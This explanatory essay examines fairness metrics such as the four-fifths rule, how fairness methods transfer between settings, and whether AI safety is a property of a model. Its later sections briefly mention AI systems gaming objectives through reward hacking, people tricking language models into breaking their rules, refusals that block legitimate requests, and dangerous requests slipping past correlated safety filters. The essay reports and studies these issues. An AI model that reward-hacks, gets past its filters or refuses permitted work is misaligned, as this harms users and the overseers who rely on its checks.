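A rule of thumb from employment law shows how much a formula can leave out. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that a hiring requirement can be illegal if it disproportionately excludes minority candidates, whatever the employer intended. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), a 1991 law codified this doctrine, called disparate impact. It is now part of Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act.

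In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted guidelines for employers that include the four-fifths rule. An official divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the result is below 0.8, the agencies generally regard it as evidence of a harmful disparity. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women pass a physical test for firefighters. The ratio is 42/60, or 0.7, so the test fails the rule. If 50 women had passed, the ratio would have been 0.83, and the test would have met the rule.

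This calculation is only a first step, and a court may not use it at all. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, describe what a legal case involves:

1. The parties must settle on a comparison group. If women are under-represented among the firefighters who serve Brooklyn, the right comparison might be with the population of Brooklyn or with that of the whole of New York City.
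2. The person bringing the case must show that chance is an unlikely explanation and that the employer's practice caused the gap.
3. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
4. Even if the employer succeeds, the practice may be illegal if another one would serve the business as well and discriminate less.

An employer can fail the four-fifths rule and still win a discrimination case. For instance, a fire department can win if firefighters need the strength that its hiring test measures and no equally good test excludes fewer women.

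An employer who satisfies the rule can also lose in court. If 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women pass a test, the ratio is 0.9, which satisfies the rule, but chance would almost never produce such a gap in groups this large. If five of ten men and three of ten women pass, the ratio is only 0.6, but chance could easily explain it. This is one reason courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance.

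Computer scientists turned the rule into a fairness metric. In the 2015 paper that Friedler and Venkatasubramanian co-wrote, a dataset "has disparate impact" if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes is at most 80% of the majority's. Watkins and colleagues traced the changes needed to get from the guidelines to this formula. The formula turns what agencies "generally" regarded as evidence into a definition, and it applies to any favourable outcome instead of only employment decisions. It also divides people into just two groups and compares the minority with the majority instead of with the group that has the highest rate.

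These changes can reverse the result. Suppose an employer hires 50% of applicants from the majority, 70% from one minority and 45% from another. Under the guidelines, the second minority's ratio is 45/70, or 0.64, which is evidence of a problem. Compared with the majority, its ratio is 45/50, or 0.9, so that evidence disappears. If the two minorities are the same size and the analyst merges them, the combined group's ratio to the majority is 1.15.

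The result also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. If a court releases 90% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio of release rates is 0.89, which passes, but the court jails the second group at twice the rate of the first.

Some of these errors can be fixed mathematically. Watkins and colleagues suggest a formula that compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate and reports the worst ratio. This would catch the problem in the hiring example, but it would still omit the employer's reasons and the search for a less discriminatory alternative.

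The metric spread through free software. Watkins and colleagues reviewed seven fairness toolkits, which developers use to check their models, and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. The four toolkits with public download counts had been downloaded more than 600,000 times in total by February 2022. The documentation for Aequitas treated any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair and applied this range to other metrics, including false positive rates. Audit-AI's developers described the threshold as a legal requirement and extended it beyond employment.

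Microsoft's Fairlearn, the most downloaded of the four toolkits, included no suggested threshold and carried a warning about the abstraction traps. One data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn took the 80% figure from a rival toolkit.

The survey covers what toolkit developers wrote and contains little evidence about what users did. Some users may have known that a ratio of 0.85 would not protect them in court.

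### A change of federal policy

US policy since 2025 is a useful test of the idea that fairness is contestable. In April 2025, President Trump's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. The department objected that the guidelines allow liability for unequal effects alone and, HR Dive reported, "pressure employers to engage in race-based decisionmaking".

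According to Mondaq's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, the Justice Department would still permit using such disparities to help find intentional discrimination. The Departments of Transportation and Labor removed disparate impact from their civil rights rules in June and July, and the Education Department did the same in July, as reported in ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

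In October, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines, which probably include the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* explains that this would not remove disparate impact from Title VII, which only Congress can change. Private plaintiffs can still sue. Fourteen state attorneys general have declared that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable, and Illinois and New Jersey have adopted rules against hiring software with discriminatory effects.

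An employer whose ratio is still 0.7 therefore faces much less risk of federal enforcement than in 2024, but more risk under some states' laws. The disagreement is partly about what is fair, which a better formula could not settle. The administration holds that the law should treat people as individuals and forbid intentional discrimination. Supporters of disparate-impact rules consider it unfair to exclude one group disproportionately without a good business reason, even by accident.

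The same events show that a statistic can remain useful after the government rejects the theory behind it. The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) notes that agencies that dropped the doctrine still expect organisations to keep the data, because a large unexplained gap can be evidence of intentional discrimination.

The EEOC, however, is moving to stop collecting some of this data. Since 1966, it has required large employers to report each year how many workers of each sex and race they employ in each job category. Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) reports that a final rule to end this requirement went to the White House for review in November.

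### The case for formulas

The best arguments for formal methods are about what people can learn by writing fairness as a formula. Defenders of these methods rarely claim that a formula captures everything fairness means.

Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, argue that formalisation forces people to state their goals. A legislature can tell judges to protect the public and treat defendants equally without noticing that these aims may conflict. A programmer cannot turn the instruction into code until someone specifies what each aim means and how much it counts. Once these choices are written down, other people can inspect them and object.

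The COMPAS dispute supports this argument. "The score should work equally well for everyone" sounds like a single demand, but algebra showed that it contained at least two incompatible ones. Judges had presumably made the same trade-off for as long as they had estimated risk, but nobody could see it in their decisions. Abebe and colleagues add that a formal result can expose the limits of a technical fix. A county that knows no score will satisfy both sides has a reason to reconsider what it does with the scores. Abebe and colleagues also acknowledge that formalisation can draw attention to whatever is easiest to quantify.

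*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) proposes judging metrics the way social scientists judge measurements. Social scientists often study constructs, such as intelligence or poverty, that nobody can observe directly. They infer these constructs from things they can observe, for example by using income to measure a person's social and economic position. They then test whether the measurement is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when repeated under similar conditions, and valid, meaning that it captures the intended construct.

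Validity has several parts, and each gives an auditor something definite to check. If she uses equal false positive rates to measure a court's fairness, she might ask:

- Does the metric cover the important parts of the concept? It leaves out whether defendants could challenge their scores. This is a question of content validity.
- Does it agree with other reasonable measures of the same thing? In Broward County, it disagreed with predictive parity. Researchers call such agreement convergent validity.
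- Does it respond to things it is not supposed to measure? A change in base rates can move it even if the court treats everyone as before. This concerns discriminant validity.
- What happens when people start using it? A court might change its behaviour only to improve the figure. This is consequential validity.

The abstraction traps replace a general complaint that formulas miss the context with a list of specific faults, some of which a designer can correct. Designers of AI safety tests can check for the same faults.

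Jacobs and Wallach agree with much of what Selbst and colleagues argue. They call fairness an essentially contested construct, one that people understand in different ways for good reasons. In their view, ProPublica and Northpointe were relying on different ideas of what fairness is, rather than proposing rival measurements of the same thing. Measurement theory helps people see this disagreement but does not resolve it.

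Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, are more critical of the formulas. They compare fairness metrics to ideal theory in political philosophy, which describes a perfectly just society and then measures how far the real one falls short. Two groups might have equal error rates in a just world, but the size of the gap between their actual rates does not show how it arose, who is responsible for it or what would happen if someone tried to close it.

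For the two groups in the table above, a court could equalise the false positive rates of 40% and 17% by wrongly flagging 160 more people in group B. The metric would improve, nobody in group A would be better off, and 160 people could be jailed for no reason. This is an objection to using the metric as a target, but an auditor could still use the gap as a reason to find out why the groups differ.

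### Is the conflict unavoidable?

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) argues that the impossibility results seem so discouraging because they are framed narrowly. They apply to a single decision, such as whether to flag a defendant, and treat its context as fixed, including the groups' different base rates and the harm that follows from a high score. Green thinks reformers should work on both, by trying to reduce the social inequalities that make the base rates differ and by reducing the harm that a high score leads to.

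In the pretrial example, a false positive rate of 40% in one group and 17% in another is a serious injustice if a flag leads to jail, but a minor inconvenience if it leads to a text message before the hearing. Base rates can also depend partly on the court, as in the earlier example of strict release conditions. If the court drops those conditions, the groups' base rates may move closer together, and equal base rates are an exception to the theorem.

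Green's argument does not change the theorem. As long as base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no score will meet all three conditions, however mild the consequences. Some decisions also remain harsh however they are framed. A court that abolishes bail for minor offences still has to decide whether to release a man accused of murder, and a hospital with one liver and two patients who need it cannot make the choice less serious. Green gives good reasons to ask whether the conflict has to matter so much in a given case, but he does not show that institutions can always avoid it.

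### Which claim survives?

The claim that mathematics cannot determine which of several conflicting definitions of fairness to use is sound. Both Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. proved that the definitions conflict but left the choice to others, and none of the replies offers a mathematical way to make it. But this is a weak objection to formal methods, because researchers found the conflict by using them, and a court that avoided formulas would face the same choice without knowing it.

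The claim that no formula captures fairness is harder to assess, partly because Selbst and colleagues present it as a concern rather than a proven result. The four-fifths rule supports a moderate version of the claim. A better formula could correct the comparison group and account for chance, but it could not determine whether an employer's reason was good enough or whether unequal effects without intent are unfair. Those questions call for a judgement that other people can challenge, and the answers have changed within a few years.

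These losses do not make fairness metrics useless or meaningless. Selbst and colleagues write that avoiding the formalism trap need not mean rejecting mathematics. They worry that researchers will treat the problem as solved once they have a formula, which sociologists call closure. An auditor who reports that a hiring test has a ratio of 0.7 has found something the employer should explain. Labeling a ratio of 0.8 a "pass", as Aequitas did, goes further, because whether the employer's explanation is good enough is for a court to decide.

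## Does a method that works in one setting work in another?

A method that makes a model fairer in one setting may have no effect in another, or may make the model less fair. Its success in the first setting does not show what it will do in the second. Designers who overlook this fall into the portability trap. Developers did so when their toolkits applied the four-fifths rule outside employment.

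Selbst and colleagues blame the trap partly on how programmers learn to judge code. Programmers consider code that works anywhere more elegant than code written for one customer. Machine learning makes reusable code easy to write because its standard libraries work the same way whatever the data describe.

Researchers who turned to fairness kept this habit. Many chose one definition of fairness and built a reusable module to satisfy it. One well-regarded paper is entirely about putting a "fair wrapper" around any classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories).

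The simplest kind of wrapper changes only the cut-offs. Suppose a bank's classifier scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the bank wants to approve the same share of applicants from group A and group B. In its past data, 40% of group A scored at least 60 and 40% of group B scored at least 52. The wrapper therefore sets the cut-off at 60 for group A and 52 for group B. It works with any classifier because it uses only the scores and each person's group.

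The wrapper also depends on assumptions that aren't in its code. One is that future applicants will resemble past ones. If the bank opens a branch in a city where 45% of group A and 30% of group B pass these cut-offs, the approval rates are no longer equal. The bank can fix this by calculating new cut-offs from local data, but it can't use that data to determine whether equal approval rates were the right goal.

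### Two views of the same applicants

Whether they were depends on what the bank believes about its data. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the facts she can record. An employer may want people who know the job, for example, but see only their years of experience. Friedler and colleagues describe two views of how the qualities and the records are related:

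- "What you see is what you get" holds that the records measure the important qualities closely enough. If one group has less experience on paper, it knows less about the job.
- "We're all equal" holds that the groups are alike in the qualities that matter for the task. A gap in their records must then come from somewhere else, such as employers who were slow to give members of one group their first job.

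People hold the second view for two different reasons, but both lead to the same mathematics. Some believe it is factually true. Others accept that the groups may differ but think people should not lose out because of circumstances they could not control, such as a bad local school.

In an invented example, an employer has 80 jobs and 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| Years of experience | Group A | Group B |
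|---|---|---|
| At least 4 | 60 | 40 |
| At least 5 | 50 | 30 |
| At least 6 | 40 | 20 |

An employer who takes the records at face value hires everyone with at least five years, 50 people from group A and 30 from group B. An employer who thinks the groups know the job equally well wants to hire 40 from each, so she requires six years from group A and four from group B.

Both employers have the same table, but each would reverse the other's policy. The first sees ten people in group A losing jobs to ten people in group B who know less, and calls this unfair. The second sees two equally able groups hired at rates of 50% and 30%, and calls this discrimination.

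Friedler and colleagues proved that each kind of correction works under its own view, but neither guarantee holds under the other view. Treating people with similar records similarly is fair if the records are accurate, although a yes-or-no decision will always separate some nearly identical people at the cut-off. Giving groups similar results avoids discrimination if the groups are alike.

The employer could give applicants a practical test. If people in group B with four years' experience do as well as people in group A with six, the second view looks better for this job. But the test is another record and may have the same problem as the first.

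A wrapper that equalises selection rates assumes the groups are alike. This may be reasonable for hiring, but a hospital that used the same wrapper to choose patients for breast cancer screening would invite men and women at the same rate, with no warning from the software.

### What a shift in the data can represent

Computer scientists have long known that a model trained in one place can fail in another, and they have developed methods to deal with this, called domain adaptation and transfer learning. Selbst and colleagues accept that these methods allow some reuse, but object that they represent a new context only as a change in the joint distribution of features and labels. This distribution gives the frequency of every combination of recorded facts and outcomes, such as the share of defendants who are under 25, have a charge pending and miss court.

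Designers can sometimes adapt a tool to a new setting by reweighting its training data. Suppose 20% of defendants are under 25 in one county and 40% are in the next, but defendants of the same age behave alike in both. A designer can give each defendant under 25 in the first county's data a weight of 2 and each older defendant a weight of 0.75. She can then retrain the tool on the reweighted data, which match the second county's mix of ages.

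Some changes of setting leave the data distribution the same. Suppose defendants in two counties have the same records and miss court equally often. In one county, defendants flagged as likely to miss court get a text message before the hearing, and in the other they are jailed. A method that uses only the joint distribution of records and court attendance will recommend the same cut-off in both counties, although a wrong flag does far more harm in the second.

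The designer can set the program to treat a wrong flag as more harmful in the second county, but she has to learn from the court that it is. Jail might eventually change the data, as strict release conditions did in an earlier example, but by then the court will already have jailed people.

Data can also show a change without showing its cause. If recorded missed hearings rise from 20% to 30%, defendants may be missing more hearings, or clerks may have started to record absences they used to excuse. A designer should adjust the risk scores in the first case and question the records in the second.

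The objection is therefore correct, but it doesn't settle how well fairness methods work under changes that a distribution can represent. Researchers have tested this.

### Fifty states

For years, researchers used the same dataset, UCI Adult, to test many methods meant to work across settings. It comes from a 1994 US census survey and records whether each of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues counted more than 300 algorithmic fairness papers that used it.

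The $50,000 income cutoff made the data unusual. About 88% of Black people earned less than that in 1994, so a model could be right about most of them by predicting a low income for everyone. A standard model was 91.4% accurate for Black people and 85% accurate overall, although models often do worse for disadvantaged groups. When Ding and colleagues moved the cutoff to about $25,000, making the model fairer reduced its accuracy much more than it had at $50,000. A researcher who had tested a method only at $50,000 would have underestimated how much it could reduce accuracy.

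Ding and colleagues built new datasets from census surveys of all fifty states from 2014 to 2018. They trained a model for each state to predict who earned more than $50,000. They then applied three methods meant to produce demographic parity, which here means predicting a high income for the same share of each racial group.

A method that rewrites the training data reduced the gap between groups by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Adjusting the cut-offs lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others. When Ding and colleagues trained a model in one state, adjusted it to achieve parity there and tested it in the other 49, its accuracy and fairness changed unpredictably.

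They also compared a single national model with separate models for each state. The gap is the share of white people the model predicts to have a high income minus the same share for Black people.

| | National model: accuracy, gap | State models: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 81.7%, 17.7 points | 82.8%, 16.9 points |
| Rewritten training data | 78.7%, 16.6 points | 79.4%, 14.0 points |
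| Adjusted cut-offs | 79.2%, 0.3 points | 80.2%, −0.6 points |

Adjusting the cut-offs almost closed the gap either way. State models were about one point more accurate even without a fairness method, so that gain came mainly from fitting the model locally. The method worked fairly well in new settings when Ding and colleagues refitted it to the people it would be used on, but cut-offs fitted in one state did not work well in another. A national gap near zero can also hide gaps in individual states that cancel out.

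Applying a model to a later year mattered less than applying it to a different place. Models trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but those that had achieved parity kept it. But five years is a short period, and nobody used the predictions to make decisions, so people had no reason to react to them as they would to a bail tool.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) reports a more recent test on the same kind of data, in which models were trained in California, tuned on three other states and tested on 11 more. Two standard methods for equalising error rates missed their fairness target in every test state. A new method, designed to keep a model's fairness stable when the population changes, came closest to the target in all of them. Designers can thus make a method more portable if they know what sort of change to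 expect.

### Two medical models

Medical models are a harder test because hospitals differ in more than the make-up of their populations. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 12,024 American cases to identify skin conditions from photographs and basic facts about the patient. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05% on other American cases, but by up to 12.86% on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

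To find the cause, Schrouff and colleagues tested one part of the data at a time. The Colombian patients were older, which could by itself change the mix of diseases, so the team weighted the cases to match age and sex and compared the conditions again. Three of the 27 condition categories still differed in frequency. The photographs also differed, even after a similar correction. Because so many things differed at once, no standard method could guarantee that the model's fairness would carry over.

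Their second model used hospital records to predict which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. They trained it on patients from general units and tested it on patients from the cardiac units of the same hospital. Its accuracy differed by about 7% between age groups in both types of unit, but it performed poorly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and well for that age group in the cardiac units.

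Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates between age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap there fell from 7% to 0.8%. In the same hospital's cardiac units, the accuracy gap rose to 11.4% and the gap in error rates rose from 0.05 to 0.16, probably because the adjustment corrected for a pattern that those units did not have.

Schrouff and colleagues also set out conditions under which fairness does carry over to a new setting, and these depend on the metric. Error rates stay equal across groups if people in the same group with the same outcome have similar records in both settings, because the model then scores them as it did before. Flagging rates stay equal if each group as a whole has similar records in both settings.

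The pretrial tool described earlier flagged 32% of defendants when 20% of them missed court. With the same error rates, it would flag 39% if 40% missed court. If missed hearings rise this much in only one of two groups, the tool can keep equal error rates but will no longer flag the groups equally often. A designer who promises that a tool will stay fair in the next county therefore has to specify whether "fair" means equal error rates or equal flagging rates.

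### The Boeing 737 MAX

Safety engineers know from aviation that a method that works in one setting may fail in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Boeing 737 MAX as part of a wider argument about what AI developers can learn from disasters.

The aircraft's engines were larger and mounted further forward and higher than before, which could push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to push the noses of two aircraft down repeatedly. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

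According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that the MCAS software's good record on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the software worked differently on the 737 MAX, and pilots did not know about the differences.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, supports much of this account. It quotes a joint review in which aviation authorities concluded that MCAS should have counted as a novelty because it differed in important ways from the version on the tanker. This confirms that the tanker's record was weak evidence, though the claim that Boeing relied on that record in dealing with regulators comes from Kroll and colleagues.

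The House report documents another attempt to make MCAS look familiar. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. One wrote that if they emphasised that it was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told regulators about MCAS and had called it new, and the report accepts that some of Boeing's documents did so.

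Boeing also changed the software after describing it. In March 2016, managers approved a redesign that let MCAS activate at lower speeds. On the same day, a Boeing pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign.

Safety also depended on the pilots. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Airline pilots would have to recognise the same problem, but their manuals did not mention MCAS.

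This mistake about context was not entirely innocent. Kroll and colleagues present the case as an example of business pressure, and the House report shows that employees worried about the cost of new manuals and training. A company can save money by saying that a component has already been shown to work elsewhere, which is a reason for regulators to check the claim.

### When is it reasonable to reuse a method?

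Defenders of reuse can point out that building every tool locally also has risks. The thousands of people who use a popular software library have found errors that would go unnoticed in one county's private code. A small county may also have too little data to build a good tool. If only 50 people in a group came to court last year, an estimated false positive rate of 25% for that group could be off by 12 percentage points in either direction.

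Reuse also often succeeds. Models in the census study kept their parity for years, and cut-offs worked well when researchers refitted them. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) reports that methods for removing bias can move between quite different problems if the problems are mathematically equivalent. In its tests, accuracy for the worst-served group differed by less than 3% between such problems. A designer would first have to show that the two problems are equivalent, and she could not learn from a match between datasets whether a flagged person will be sent a message or jailed.

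This reply is convincing for code but much less so for fitted cut-offs or definitions of fairness. A county can safely borrow the program that calculates cut-offs, but it should calculate its own cut-offs. Test results also often don't hold in a new setting, as when a developer measures a model's refusal rate in English and cites it for users who write in other languages. The evidence supports requiring whoever uses a tool in a new setting to show again that it is fair. Selbst and colleagues go too far if they mean that a tool designed with its social setting in mind can never be used in another.

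Before reusing a fairness method, a designer would need to check at least the following:

- Do the records mean the same thing in both places? A strict court and a lenient one may record the same absence differently.
- Does the method's view of the groups suit the new decision? Equal selection rates may make sense for hiring and be dangerous in medicine.
- Have the data changed in a way that affects the chosen metric? The tests that Schrouff and colleagues used can reveal such changes, given a sample from the new setting.
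- Who will act on the output, and what will happen to the people it flags? Selbst and colleagues would have designers examine the "user script", the assumptions about users that a design contains.

The third check is least reliable in counties with few local cases, which most need to borrow a risk tool from elsewhere. With so few cases, a statistical test can easily miss a real difference, and Schrouff and colleagues warn against treating a test that finds no difference as proof that nothing has changed. They suggest that a hospital first run a model without letting it affect anyone's care and compare its predictions with what happens. A court could do the same with a risk tool, although the selective labels problem would remain for the defendants it jailed.

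## Is safety, like fairness, not a property of the model?

The argument about fairness applies reasonably well to safety when the danger is misuse, because a model seldom has information about what a person will do with its answer. It applies less well to dangers from the model's own behavior. Some AI systems now carry out long tasks unsupervised, and their actions depend on how their developers trained them as well as on where they run.

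### The five traps in safety research

In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) applied the five traps to AI safety research, which they discussed alongside fair machine learning and the design of robots and vehicles that operate around people. They identified the main concern as extinction in AI safety, inequality in fair machine learning, and accidents in the design of robots and vehicles.

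In their account, AI safety is partly an attempt to avoid the framing trap. An ordinary AI researcher asks how well a system pursues the goal its designers wrote down. A safety researcher also asks whether that is the goal they meant, and what a powerful system might do to the world if it isn't.

But the answers were largely mathematical. One approach treats a person and a machine as players in a game where the machine must infer the person's goal from her behaviour. Such work often assumes that the players are perfectly rational. Andrus and colleagues warn that all three fields could fall into the formalism trap, and they find that AI safety researchers consider ripple effects only "in a narrowly formal manner". Their example is the self-driving car, which can change traffic and even the design of roads. Researchers add these changes to their models as extra variables but rarely ask whether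 self-driving cars should become the main form of transport.

The paper is mainly about how to train graduate students, and it reports no experiment. It predates ChatGPT, so the safety research it describes is mostly about future machines, and it does not discuss refusal rates or capability thresholds. It makes a reasonable case that safety researchers can leave out the same things as fairness researchers, but that is a separate question from whether safety is a property of the model.

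### Phishing emails

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. For example, it might mention that a project deadline is close and include a link to click for details. All of the malicious content is on the web page behind the link, and a language model writes the email without access to that page.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) use the example of phishing emails to argue that a model lacks the information it would need to prevent misuse. The only way to make it refuse to write any phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

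If attackers and honest users send identical requests, a model that judges only the request will refuse the same share of both. Suppose that 30% of attackers reveal their purpose and the other 70% write requests that look like everyone else's. The model can refuse the first 30% without refusing any honest users. To stop 90% of attackers, it must also refuse six out of seven of the rest, and therefore six out of seven honest users. Attackers who notice this will stop revealing their purpose, which makes the model's task harder.

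Narayanan and Kapoor give other examples of the same problem. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask general bioengineering questions that students and drug companies also ask. A propagandist could have a truthful model summarise real news stories and add misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading information on social media had 50 times the effect of false information. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) likewise argues that safety systems sometimes refuse legitimate requests and allow harmful ones because they lack information about who is asking and why.

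Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we must specify a context "before we can even meaningfully ask an AI safety question". This would make "this model is safe" a severe category mistake, like "Saturday is in bed".

Their exceptions show that they mean something weaker. They accept that AI-generated child sexual abuse material is wrong however it is used, and that developers should train models to refuse to produce it. Their second exception is copyrighted text that a model has memorised and repeats. They also limit the argument mainly to misuse, and think it applies "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

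### Accidents in which every part works

Safety engineers look beyond the model for a different reason. Suppose a hospital's AI model correctly recommends 40 milligrams of a drug per day. The ordering software is designed to take the amount for a single dose, so it schedules 40 milligrams four times a day. The patient receives 160 milligrams a day, although the model and the software both met their specifications.

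Kroll and colleagues draw on system safety, the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system and its controls. They call safety emergent, meaning that it depends on how parts interact and is hard to describe by looking at the parts separately. An accident can therefore happen even when no part has failed.

One of their examples is a model that selected American patients for extra care. Its developers used past medical costs to measure how ill a patient was. Black patients spend far less on care than equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated how much care they needed. The developers were concerned about bias but did not notice that this measure would cause it. Testing how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

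Kroll and colleagues call good results on tests of the model necessary for responsible design but insufficient to establish safety. They say the same of general-purpose models, even though such a model can look like a complete system by itself.

They are less convincing when they reject questions about risk "from AI" and from hypothetical future inventions. They worry that these questions distract from how components interact in real systems. But system safety also tries to find hazards before anyone builds the system, and an engineer can ask how a more capable model would interact with an existing hospital or power grid.

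### What safety researchers study

Silva and Oduro (2026) found in *Whose Safety?* that safety researchers rarely study people and products in use, although one would expect them to if safety depends on whole systems. The paper is mainly about the neglect of anti-Black racism in AI safety, but Silva and Oduro also counted the kinds of evidence that researchers use.

Language models classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 using their titles and abstracts, and identified 2,182 on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics, which includes fairness. A paper could use several kinds of evidence.

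| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

About 24 of the safety papers studied people, and about 17 used evidence from deployed systems. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers were about interpreting a model's internals, attacking it to find weaknesses, or training it to behave as intended. Ethics papers used evidence from people and products more often, but most of them also relied on automated metrics, which fits Selbst and colleagues' 2019 complaint about fairness research.

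The exact percentages are less certain than they look. Silva and Oduro had a second language model repeat some of the labeling, and the two models agreed on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper as ethics or safety. But Silva and Oduro report no such check for the labels in the table. An abstract may also leave out a small user study that appears later in the paper.

Silva and Oduro's results also depend on their definition of safety. They counted work on highly capable systems as safety and put most research on the reliability of narrower models in another category. Of the papers an earlier study had labelled as safety, they gave only 27% the same label. Their sample excludes journals, preprints and company reports. It contains just 11 papers on testing for dangerous capabilities, probably in part because developers and government institutes often publish such tests themselves.

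None of this is likely to raise the 1% to a large share of conference papers. But a count of what researchers study doesn't show whether they are wrong to study it. If some dangers come from the model, examining models is a sensible way to find them.

### When changing the model makes sense

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He argues that it sometimes makes sense to improve safety by changing the model and sometimes by changing the product or the setting around it. Choosing between these approaches takes care, and he considers blanket statements against either approach unhelpful.

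O'Keefe has replaced the question of what safety is a property of with the question of where people should act, and the two can have different answers. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its software should limit the force it uses. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to switch off its autonomous mode before they approach. The table adds invented numbers of injuries per year to this example.

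| | Care home | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | 10 | 1 |
| Software that limits force | 2 | 1 |

The original software's safety depends on the building, since it injures ten people in the care home and one in the other building. Changing the software is still a very good idea in the care home, where the change prevents eight injuries.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, because they say training models to behave well is not useless. They disagree with O'Keefe mainly about how much it can achieve. For phishing, they would rely on email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. Changing the model looks more attractive when a behaviour is harmful in most settings, or when the developer will have no control over those settings. A company that lets anyone download a model cannot watch how people use it or close a user's account, although users can retrain the model to undo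 the company's changes.

In a comment on the essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, a law teacher made the related objection that governments require planes and medicines to be safe in ordinary use, even though people can misuse both.

### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, use "downstream safety" for the traditional assessment of a product in the place where people will use it, and "upstream safety" for the assessment of a general-purpose AI model before anyone has chosen a use. Refusal rates and capability thresholds are upstream measures.

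The car industry's safety standard similarly allows a company to assess a part "out of context". One of the three engineers advised on such an assessment of an electric motor for cars. A car might have one motor for each wheel, a single motor on the rear axle, or one at the back and one for each front wheel. The assessment had to cover what a fault would do in every arrangement. This was harder than analysing one actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

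Upstream results are also hard to interpret. A traditional safety target might allow one dangerous failure in a million hours or operations, whereas people testing language models succeeded in tricking them into breaking their rules tens of percent of the time. McDermid and colleagues say that this rate looks very far from acceptable, but that whether it is acceptable depends on how people use the model.

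They nevertheless think that upstream safety "remains a river in its own right". A shipping regulator can check a program that plans voyages, but has neither the legal power nor the staff to consider an AI model's effect on elections. Some dangers also cross industries. If the booking systems for trains, planes and ferries all depended on one model, a single fault could stop them all at once. Someone who assessed only the ferry company's system might miss that danger.

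Safety engineers call this a common mode failure, and it can also defeat protections around a model. Suppose a developer uses two filters to catch dangerous requests, and each misses 10% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous requests get past both. If both filters were trained on the same data and miss the same requests, 10% get through, and the second filter adds nothing. Testing each filter separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because each would catch 90% either way. McDermid and colleagues therefore doubt proposals to use one AI model to check another, unless the two differ in design and training data.

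This supports both sides of the argument. A fault in one model can spread to every product that uses it, so people need to study the model. But the strength of two filters together is not a property of either one.

### Is there more agreement about harm?

Much of the case against fairness metrics rests on disagreement about what fairness requires. Almost everyone agrees that a deliberately caused pandemic would be a catastrophe, so a developer who measures whether a model could help cause one does not have to settle a dispute like the one between ProPublica and Northpointe over what counts as bias.

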